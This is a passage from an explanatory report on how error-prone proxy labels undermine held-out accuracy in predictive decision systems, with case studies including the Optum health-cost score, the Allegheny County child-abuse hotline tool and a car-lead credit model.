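A department that can review only 1,000 claims needs the riskiest claims at the top of the list, but it may not need to know the exact chance of fraud. If a and b are the same for every claim and add up to less than 1, recorded risk r rises in a straight line with true risk, with a slope of 1 − a − b, so a higher true risk always means a higher recorded risk. A model that ranks claims correctly by their recorded risk then also ranks them correctly by their risk of fraud.

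The cut-off still needs adjusting. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, a claim with a 50% chance of being fraudulent has a recorded risk of 30%, so a department that wanted to review every claim more likely than not to be fraudulent should set the cut-off at 0.3. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) describes as well known the result that, under these conditions, the best classifiers for the recorded and true labels differ only in their cut-off. The AUC depends only on ranking, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a 2015 proof by Menon and colleagues that the same scores maximise it against both sets of labels.

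Constant error rates are a strong assumption. Suppose reviewers never mark an honest claim as inaccurate, catch every fraud in one group, and miss half the frauds in another. If the true fraud rates are 30% in the first group and 40% in the second, the recorded rates will be 30% and 20%, and the first group will wrongly appear riskier. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would send reviewers to the wrong group first, and we couldn't detect the mistake from its AUC against those labels.

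Error rates do differ this much in practice. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reanalyses data on medical costs used as a proxy for patients' need. Among patients outside a programme of extra care, a was 0.37 and b was 0.39. Among those enrolled in it, a was 0.64 and b was 0.13, perhaps because closer supervision leads to more spending on people who are equally ill. If those rates applied to everyone in each group, an enrolled patient with a 20% chance of high need would have a 69% chance of high costs, while a patient outside the programme with an 80% chance of high need would have a 56% chance. These estimates of a and b depend on another recorded measure of health, but that measure would have to contain a large error for the two groups' rates to be equal.

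If the chance of a label error varies from case to case, a correct ranking requires further conditions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives some sufficient conditions, which require the chance of an error to be related in particular ways to the true probability of the outcome. The labels alone are not enough to check whether those conditions hold.

### Why more data do not help

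A larger test set reduces only the uncertainty from sampling. With 200,000 test cases instead of 2,000, the confidence interval around a measured error of 10% would shrink to about 9.9% to 10.1%. But the same investigators label the extra cases, so the labels contain the same mistakes in the same proportions. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the true error could still be anything from 10% to 30%.

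*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) shows how to correct accuracy and related measures for error-prone labels. The corrections require the probability of each recorded label given the correct one, and the share of cases that truly belong to each class. These are a, b and p in this report's notation, and someone has to supply the missing values before making the correction. Su also reviewed earlier methods for training models on error-prone labels and found that their developers had kept a set of correct labels for testing. Builders of a fraud or child-welfare model usually have no such set.

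Adding features to a model can make its predictions of the target worse. Builders often include every variable they have, reasoning that a useful one will improve the predictions and a useless one will do little harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this reasoning holds for the proxy but can fail for the target.

Their main example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people each had three arrests last year. Half of all offences lead to an arrest in the first person's heavily policed neighbourhood, but only a quarter do in the second person's. The first person therefore probably committed about six offences and the second about 12. If both move halfway towards an average of eight offences this year, the first will commit seven, with 3.5 expected arrests, and the second will commit ten, with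 2.5 expected arrests. Someone who knows the neighbourhoods can correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but would be wrong to conclude that this person will commit more crime. Someone who knew only last year's arrests would at least give both people the same score.

The general result is a formula for what happens when builders add a feature to a model that already predicts the proxy as well as its existing features allow. Let V be the fall in the model's mean squared error against the proxy. Let C be the average covariance between the new predictions and the target among people who are alike on the old features; it is positive if higher predictions go with higher values of the target. Then:

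change in error against the target = V − 2C

The new feature reduces the error against the target only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, that error rises by at least as much as the error against the proxy falls. Builders can calculate V from held-out data, but they can't calculate C without the target. The traditional advice is right in one special case, when the proxy is the target plus random noise unrelated to any of the features, because C then equals V and both errors fall by the same amount.

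The researchers also simulated the arrest example. The equations are in the preprint (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), and every variable has a variance of 1. With their settings and no effect of neighbourhood on offending, adding neighbourhood to the model reduces the error in predicting arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error in predicting offences from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than giving everyone the average score (an error of 1). If neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on offending, adding it improves both predictions.

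Data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in an American county could not show which situation is real. The researchers trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded the offences, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The model without the district was better if, among people of the same age and record, those from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend, while the model with it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

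A second case used medical data that did include a measure of later health. It compared two models that predicted costs. One had 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described the patient's current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, made to protect patients' privacy, and a count of diagnosed diseases can miss people who seldom see a doctor. Even so, the case is good evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations, and that choosing features by held-out accuracy can make a system worse at its intended task.

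### Equally accurate models that measure different things

Held-out accuracy can also fail to show what a model measures. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) considers models whose outputs people treat as measurements, like thermometer readings. Two thermometers that disagree more as the weather gets hotter can't both be measuring temperature properly, even if their average errors are the same. Žliobaitė calls a learned measurement stable if equally legitimate models from the same training procedure give about the same value for the same thing. These could be models retrained on new data or built from a different set of sensors.

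The experiment used public data from air-quality sensors, along with a record of the temperature. Žliobaitė trained two simple linear models to estimate temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors, then tested them on a later period. The models had similar errors, were about equally well calibrated, and lost accuracy at similar rates when Žliobaitė added noise to their inputs. By the usual standards they were interchangeable, yet the difference between their estimates changed systematically with the true temperature.

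Žliobaitė concludes that testing a single model can't establish stability, and recommends training several models and comparing their outputs. The experiment is a demonstration with only two models, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors to make the point. The true temperature was also recorded, which limits how much accurate models can disagree. If each is typically within two degrees of the truth, they can't typically differ by more than four.

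No such limit applies to fraud or health need, where the distance from the truth is unknown. Even when the label is the standard, two models that each mismatch it in 10% of cases can disagree with each other in up to 20%. For 10,000 claimants, that would be up to 2,000 people whose treatment depends on which model the department chose.

Comparing models takes little effort and can expose a problem that held-out accuracy does not reveal. But agreement between them is weak evidence of validity, because models trained on the same biased label may all learn its bias. Žliobaitė objects to treating the outputs of unstable models as measurements, but not to using those models for prediction, ranking or decision support.

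### When the recorded outcome is the target

Sometimes the recorded outcome is exactly what the builders want to predict. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to predict medical bills, and it doesn't matter whether the patients were really ill. Then d = 0, the upper and lower bounds on the true error both equal e, and a held-out test is strong evidence that the model does what the insurer needs.

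The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues credit to Chouldechova and colleagues, can help builders find out whether they are in this position. Builders imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what concerns remain. The insurer would have no concerns about the budget. A hotline worker with a perfect forecast of foster care placements would still worry about children who are in danger but will stay at home. Since the imaginary model makes no prediction errors, worries like this usually concern the choice of proxy.

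Whether the exception applies depends on the purpose, as with DWP's inaccuracy label. If the insurer later used the same cost forecasts to choose patients for extra nursing, the target would become need, and the old test results would no longer be enough.

### Whether there is a target beyond the measure

Operationalism, associated with the physicist Percy Bridgman, is the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. An operationalist could say that "fraud risk" means only the chance that an investigator will record fraud. Held-out accuracy would then be the only kind of accuracy, because there would be no hidden Y* for the model to get wrong.

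This has some appeal for a construct such as socioeconomic status, whose true value is hard to define apart from some way of calculating it. It is much less convincing for fraud, because whether a claimant meant to deceive the department doesn't depend on what the investigator wrote down.

The objection also fails even if we accept its premises, because an organisation still has to justify what it does with the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish two accounts of validity. On the correspondence account, a measure is valid if it is connected in the right way to a real quantity, for example if the quantity causes the score. On the argument-based account, which they prefer, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. An operationalist can reject the first account, but the second still applies. For example, the prediction that an investigator would probably record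 a claim as fraud is not in itself a reason to treat the claimant as dishonest.

Operationalism would also make the choice of label more important. If a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, two offices with different rules for recording fraud are measuring different things. Even if a model predicted each with 95% accuracy, the department would still have to decide which one should affect people's payments.

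### Predictability as evidence

Accurate predictions on held-out data show that the label contains some regular information, because no model could predict pure noise in new cases.

Accurate predictions on held-out cases are evidence that the labels are reliable. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the labels of new cases, they account for 49% of the variation in those labels, so random recording errors can't make up more than the remaining 51%. Someone who mainly worried that clerks had filled in the labels carelessly would be right to have more confidence in the labels after seeing this result.

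High held-out accuracy is poor evidence of validity, because a systematic error in the label is just as easy to predict as the truth and may be easier. In the simulation of arrests, the extra predictability came from where the police were, and using it made the predictions of crime worse. Judging validity therefore requires knowing why the label is predictable. An accuracy figure doesn't show this, although a close look at the features the model relies on may suggest the reason.

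Poor predictions can also have more than one explanation. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict events in young people's lives and every model did badly. Some researchers wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable, though a small sample or missing information could also explain the result. A label that is hard to predict may still be the right one, and a builder who switches to an easier label to improve test results may move further from the target outcome.

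### Choosing between models with imperfect labels

The most technical defence of held-out testing is that error-prone labels can show which of two models is better, even though they can't show how good either one is. That comparison may be all that matters to a developer who has to deploy a model.

Under one condition, this is a theorem. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, consider label errors that are equally likely in every case, with every wrong label equally likely to replace the right one. For yes-or-no labels of which a share q are wrong, the relationship is:

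measured error = (1 − 2q) × true error + q

If q = 0.2, models with true errors of 10% and 15% have measured errors of 26% and 29%. The difference shrinks, but the order stays the same as long as q is below 0.5. Toner and Storkey also prove that this is the only kind of label error for which the model with the lowest measured error is guaranteed to have the lowest true error, whatever the models and the data.

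The method sometimes works well even without the guarantee. Toner and Storkey used error-prone labels to decide when to stop training neural networks on images, which amounts to choosing between successive versions of a model. In 93% of their settings, the result was as good as with correct labels, or within the margin of uncertainty, even though many settings had uneven label errors. The method did much worse in their example with decision trees, a simpler kind of model. With 42% of labels wrong in a one-sided pattern, the tree that looked best on those labels had a true accuracy 18% lower than the best one available.

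Other work on the question is similarly divided. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small set of error-prone labels is reliable for choosing a model. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions on the label errors under which a model that is nearly optimal for the recorded labels is also nearly optimal for the true ones. But *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two models on images with 40% of the labels wrong and found that their ranking depended strongly on how the errors arose. Having people recheck 10% of the labels, starting with the most suspicious, reduced the problem.

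Results from standard image collections help explain the disagreement. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. According to a summary in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full test sets of two of these collections. The ranking did reverse when researchers increased the share of images whose original labels were wrong. On one collection, a smaller network overtook a larger one after that share rose by six percentage points. *BigO(Bench)* attributes the reversals to the models having learned from data with the same kinds of mistakes.

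Models in automated decision systems learn from their proxies in the same way, and the proxies are often wrong far more than 3% of the time. The theorem's condition is also implausible for these models, because investigators don't make mistakes at the same rate about every kind of claimant. Most of the favourable experiments used artificial errors and kept the correct label the most common one for each kind of image. Keeping the correct label most common is not enough for a system that ranks people by a fairly rare outcome. In the example of the two groups with true fraud rates of 30% and 40%, "no fraud" is the most common label in both groups before and after the reviewers' mistakes, but the mistakes still reverse the ranking.

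Error-prone labels are therefore most useful when the mistakes are close to random. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for comparing the accuracy of two models on a fixed budget, it is better to collect one imperfect label for each of many cases than several labels for each of fewer cases. But the comparison can't show whether the more accurate model is good enough to use. Measured error rates of 26% and 29% could come from models with true error rates of 10% and 15% tested on labels with many random mistakes, or from models with true error rates of 26% and 29% tested on perfect labels.

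## How developers choose a target, and how the choice can be reviewed before training

Developers must choose a label before they can run a held-out test. They often settle on one gradually, as they learn what data they have. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such choice at an American company, where one of them worked on the data science team for six months in 2017. They changed all the names in their account.

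### From a good lead to a credit score

CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor or limited credit histories who wanted to finance a car. A manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought the quality of a lead depended on the person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance.

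The obvious label was each dealer's past lending decisions, but few dealers shared them. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads, and its analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan. The team therefore tried to predict which of the other leads had scores above 500. The team had now replaced lead quality with a dealer's willingness to lend, then with the dealer's recorded decisions, and finally with a credit score, a sequence that Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies.

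Each step had a practical reason, but together they changed who might get a loan. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, someone with a credit score of 480 could have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people before. With the credit-score label, perhaps no dealer would see that person's details. But with matching, the model would have learned any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice.

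The project ended because the label was too hard to predict. Many of the scores came as a range from 476 to 525, which includes the threshold of 500, and for these people the models did slightly better than a coin flip at best. Free tax data for each zip code didn't help, and the team decided not to pay for more. One analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and didn't mention the original question of what makes a lead good. If the models had predicted the scores well, the test results would have given nobody a reason to return to that question.

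### Five criteria for a target

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, who described weighing five factors when they chose targets.

| Criterion | What the developer asks | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the concept? | To measure students' work ethic, a developer compared their grades with what their test scores would predict |
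| Predictability | Can a model predict it accurately enough? | A developer continued with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7 |
| Simplicity | Can the team explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring company gave up a model with several outcomes because the code was unreliable |
| Portability | Will it work in other places? | A veterinary project used coarse health information so that its model would work across clinics |
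| Resources | What will it cost to collect and maintain? | A developer of tutoring software used existing test scores to avoid testing pupils more often |

The interviewees were more flexible about validity than about predictability. Several had a fixed cut-off for accuracy but would accept a less valid target if it saved work or if little seemed to depend on the result. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy is a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

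One interviewee wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes and first chose a cardiovascular outcome. This proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to a measure of kidney function. That measure was closely related to the biomarkers the model used as inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had found anything beyond that relationship. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but said it would have mattered more in a clinic.

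A higher AUC can't justify swapping one target for another. Suppose one model predicts heart complications with an AUC of 0.66 and another predicts kidney complications with an AUC of 0.85. A developer who requires an AUC of at least 0.7 would keep only the kidney model. But the two AUCs are calculated against different labels, so they don't show which model is better at finding the patients doctors want to help. If the doctors mainly want to prevent heart attacks, the kidney model could easily be worse.

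Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues use the term "standard erosion" for when a team lowers one standard over successive revisions. They found signs of it in several projects, where developers had relaxed their standards of validity to get better predictions or a simpler model. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study shows that this happens but not how often.

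Some of the interviewees were stricter. One had built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The developer then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill to them, whereas the clinic would use the model on everyone who came in. The team could find no way round the problem and dropped the project.

### Clinical tools built on the data available

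Developers may also keep a target they know is wrong because they have no data on the right one. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten recent papers about tools that use the text of health records to help clinicians make decisions. They worked out which label each tool's stated purpose required and found that, in three of the papers, the developers had used a different one.

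One tool was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official priority rules, but its developers trained it on past decisions that had not always followed those rules. Another was meant to detect depression that doctors missed in cancer patients, but it learned from recorded diagnoses, so the missed cases counted as not depressed. A third was meant to choose the best treatment for lower back pain. It learned which treatments patients had been referred for, and its developers had no follow-up data on whether those treatments worked.

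The depression tool was meant to find patients whom doctors had missed, but a model that matched its labels perfectly would miss every one of them. Its developers tried several other labels that might have picked up undiagnosed cases and found none good enough.

All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but continued, citing other goals the data could support. Two could still hope to save clinicians time. The back-pain team wanted to know whether an extra source of data would improve predictions, which it could test with any consistent label. But the improvement would be useful for choosing treatments only if it carried over to the right label, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on arrests shows that it might not.

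The summaries of these papers were less frank than their discussions. According to the abstract of the back-pain paper, the extra data made models more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments", although the model had no information about which treatments were optimal. A hospital manager who read only the abstract could easily misunderstand what the tool does.

Ten papers from one narrow area of medicine are too few to show how common such mismatches are. Even among these ten, three is probably an undercount, because Kernahan and colleagues could not access the full datasets and could identify only mismatches apparent from the papers.

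### Reviewing a target by argument

A reviewer can see before training that missed cases of depression will have the wrong label. Reviewers can find many such problems by asking what the concept includes, what the proxy leaves out and what else affects the proxy. The first two questions test content validity, the extent to which a measure covers the substance of the concept. Jacobs and Wallach describe content validity as one aspect of construct validity.

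Suppose a hospital wants to predict medical acuity, meaning how severe a patient's illness is and how urgently it needs treatment, and proposes hours spent in the emergency department as a proxy. The proxy misses much of the urgency, because a patient with a ruptured artery may be in surgery within minutes and so have a very short stay. A stay can also be long for reasons other than acuity. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a patient might wait 12 hours because the department was crowded or short of staff.

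The reviewer can now predict some of the proxy's mistakes. The proxy will make patients who go straight to surgery look healthier than they are, and patients who arrive on busy nights look sicker. The hospital might count emergency surgery separately or look for a different proxy. If one of its sites is always short of staff, the hospital should also expect the proxy to exaggerate illness there.

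Reading individual cases can reveal problems that general questions miss. The developer of the veterinary project worked with a vet to define animal diseases in terms of the recorded data. They read clinical notes to find animals that the current definition misclassified, revised the definition, and repeated the process 20 to 30 times. The developer was content to stop with about 10% of cases still wrong. At the essay-scoring company, staff printed essays and asked former teachers to explain why each had received its score.

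### The oracle test on a child-abuse hotline

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe their work on Allegheny County's hotline screening tool. They separate concerns about a model's accuracy from other concerns by using the oracle test, in which they imagine an oracle that predicts the recorded event perfectly.

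The county introduced the tool in August 2016. It gives call workers a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years if the county investigates the call. The researchers chose removal because it is directly observable and they considered it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call workers also don't decide whether to remove a child. If they did, they could make the tool's predictions come true by acting on its scores.

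An oracle that predicted every child's outcome correctly would resolve some concerns about the tool. In a close copy of the original model, about 50% of Black children with the highest score were later removed from home, compared with 30% of White children, so the same score meant different things for the two groups. An oracle would eliminate this difference, along with the prediction errors that the researchers were trying to reduce by rebuilding the model. Their best new version had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the copy.

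Other concerns would remain besides mistreated children who stay at home. Race can affect who gets reported and investigated, so removal may match maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others. Removal also depends on who handles the case. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* cites research suggesting that, in some cases, a caseworker's opinion of the risk may account for most of the variation in whether children are removed.

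Chouldechova and colleagues list three further concerns that would remain even with an oracle. Workers may need to consider more than the risk of removal, for example when deciding whether to offer services to a family. They may also need to know why a child is likely to be removed, and whether any kind of help would prevent it. A different label might address the first concern, but explaining or preventing a removal requires knowledge of causes. A concern that remains with an oracle is therefore not always a reason to change the target.

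The original tool's second score estimated the chance of another call about the child if the county did not investigate. Even a perfect forecast of future calls would be a poor guide, because people call for many reasons, often when the child doesn't need protection. The county reached the same conclusion after looking at how this model had scored real cases, and its leaders never supported using the score.

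Another reason for doubt is that Pennsylvania required more people to report suspected abuse from the end of 2014, and the number of calls rose. The rise reflected the new duty to report, so it was not evidence that more children were in danger. The same caution applies to the results of Coston, Mishler and colleagues, who used another call as their proxy.

The hotline researchers also had to correct their original held-out test, which had overstated the model's accuracy, partly because siblings from the same call could appear in both the training and the test data. They divided the data again so that no child or call appeared in both. They could not have learned from any division of the data how well removal stands in for maltreatment.

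### Mismatched targets in eight systems

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues looked for the same problem across many fields. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about those people. From 47 possible examples, they picked eight that had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation to study.

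They concluded that all eight had a mismatch between the recorded target and what the developers wanted to know. They had concrete evidence for three: COMPAS, the Allegheny County tool and a system from the health company Optum that used patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. For the other five, they relied on their own analysis or on research into similar systems. One of the five is a system that scores applicants for life insurance, and the table shows the other four.

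| System | What it is meant to assess | What it predicts | A person it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Job performance | Sales, staying for a year or client ratings, depending on the job | A salesperson who sells a lot but is rude to customers |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | Depends on the college, for example whether the student enrols next autumn | A student who takes a semester off to work |
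| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Not disclosed, but possibly repayment by a set date | A borrower who repays just after that date |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Reports from other users and what moderators do about them | A user whom others report out of malice |

Mismatch is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against such systems. They conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. The mismatches are a good reason to demand a justification but a weaker reason to reject a system, because they also say that some mismatch is nearly always unavoidable. The important questions are how large the mismatch is and whom it affects, and for most of the eight systems nobody outside the companies has the data to answer them.

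They add that social scientists also use proxies, but that a mismatch can do much more harm in decisions about individuals than in research on groups. This is true of random errors, which matter little to a group's average but can still lead a lender to refuse one person a loan. But systematic errors can mislead researchers as well as lenders.

### What a review cannot settle

Reviewers can find that a proxy is sometimes wrong without learning how often. Two reviewers who list the same flaws could believe that 2% of the labels are wrong or that 40% are. If a model disagrees with its labels in 10% of cases, it is wrong about the target in 8% to 12% of cases at the first rate and in 30% to 50% at the second.

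A favourable review is also weaker evidence than an unfavourable one. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues make this point in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023) about face validity, or whether a measure appears to capture what it should. Failing this check is good reason to reject a measure, but a measure that passes may still have a flaw nobody has noticed. They propose that developers answer a set of written questions about validity when deciding whether to build a system, which would at least let others look for what the developers missed.

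Whether a review finds a problem with the target depends largely on who does it. The developer who abandoned the coeliac project might not have noticed the problem without a personal interest in biostatistics. Similarly, families who have been through an investigation, and call workers, may know things about the records that a data scientist would not think to ask about.

Reviewers can also disagree about the concept. Chouldechova and colleagues consider removal from home a good proxy for severe maltreatment, while Wang and colleagues list the same tool as a clear case of mismatch. They may disagree partly over whether the tool should predict any maltreatment or only maltreatment severe enough to require removal. More data can't settle that question, but a review can make the county state its choice.

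### Whether to fix the target in advance

Requiring developers to define the concept and commit to a target before they train anything could prevent convenient swaps. Social scientists often work in roughly this order. For example, a researcher who wants to measure mathematical ability designs a test before collecting answers.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues argue that this top-down approach rarely suits data scientists, who mostly have to reuse data collected for another purpose. They often discover what is wrong with a target only by working with it. For example, the essay-scoring company began with the most common accuracy measure in its field. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave the top score of six, and some students submitted 30 or more attempts at an essay trying to get it. The company then switched to a measure that balanced accuracy with some chance of a perfect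 score, which a strict rule against changes would have prevented.

Limited data can also lead to good ideas. The developer of the tutoring software wanted to know whether new material helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils did in an early lesson, checked its estimates against the scores it had, and then used the model for other pupils. The developer said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test scores for everyone.

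Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues therefore suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start. Developers could change the target but not lower the standards, and would have to stop if no target met them all. The diabetes developer could still have tried the kidney outcome, but would have needed to show that it was valid enough as well as easy to predict.

This seems a sensible compromise, though a minimum standard is much harder to write for validity than for accuracy. One option is to list cases that any acceptable target must get right, such as a badly neglected child who stays at home. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues suggest that developers similarly check a finished model's scores against cases whose true answer they know.

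Kernahan and colleagues are closer to the top-down view. They want the clinical goal to determine what data researchers collect, and they call for more investment in building suitable datasets. Which approach is better depends largely on whether the existing data contain any direct information about the target. The tutoring team could check its proxy against real test scores from a few schools. The back-pain team had no record of whether any patient got better, so it could not have found the best treatments without collecting new data.

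## Comparing a score with other recorded outcomes

Organisations often record several outcomes related to the target. A county that wants to find children at risk has records of foster placements, confirmed allegations, offers of services and hospital stays. Its analysts can train a model on one of these outcomes and test the scores against the others. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation, and note that researchers in education, criminal justice, child welfare and health care have used it independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, tested their hotline models against offers of services as well as foster care.

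If a score measures health need, people with higher scores should have worse blood test results and more emergencies, whatever label the model learned from. Two groups with the same score should be about equally ill. The score also shouldn't mainly reflect something unrelated to need, such as how close a patient lives to a hospital. None of these checks requires a record of need itself, but each depends on someone's judgement about which outcomes should be correlated.

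### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra doctors' appointments. Places are expensive, so organisers use a risk score to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used, the Optum system, which is one of the eight that Wang and colleagues later listed. Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial tool works, but this team had its inputs, label and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health.

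The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. At the large teaching hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

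The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They first checked the scores against costs, the outcome that the tool predicted. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An audit that checked only costs would have found almost no sign of racial bias. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

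The researchers then compared the scores with the number of chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, active in the year of the prediction. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. So the tool gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients.

Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the difference, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the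 health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate how the bias affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They took a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

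That second figure measures the gap. It is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve, because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which no tool could know in advance.

### Diagnoses and laboratory results

A count of chronic conditions is itself a crude proxy for need, because mild diabetes and life-threatening diabetes each count as one condition. Like costs, the count may understate the needs of patients who seldom see a doctor, since they tend to have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills. Black patients at this hospital made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), even though they had more chronic conditions. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients than in White patients, the comparison of diagnoses would have understated the gap in need between the two groups.

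The researchers therefore also used biomarkers, which are physical measurements that show how severe a disease is. They compared blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, and blood tests for kidney function and anaemia. Black patients had worse results on all five than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical research, the team calculated that differences of this size are associated with death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively.

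These results make the case much stronger than diagnoses alone could. A laboratory measures blood sugar the same way regardless of the patient's bills, so the fault in the cost data is unlikely to have produced the same gap in the blood tests. The two sources are still not fully independent, because someone has to order the test, and people who never see a doctor have no results.

Another possible problem was that the programme had improved the health of the people it enrolled. Since the tool had helped to choose them, this would have distorted any comparison between scores and later health. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

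### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three new models in the same way on different labels. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome that belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

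| Label used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar. The best and worst models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on any outcome, while the Black share of the top group nearly doubles. "Similar" slightly understates the differences, because the model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of them than the cost model did, which matters if the programme exists to manage chronic illness. Each model was the best at predicting its own label, so a developer who tested all three against costs would have picked the cost model.

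Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had instead picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised it to 26.9%.

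The team then contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a new label that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because they judged a label that included health by a measure of health. The result is strong evidence that the old label caused the bias, but weaker evidence that the new one captures need.

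### How much depends on the choice of target

A hospital could defend using total costs as the label if its main aim is to save money, avoidable costs if it is to prevent emergencies, and chronic conditions if it is to manage long-term illness. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much a patient's chance of selection depends on which label is used. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data. Other researchers have used the same synthetic data to estimate how often costs misclassify patients' need.

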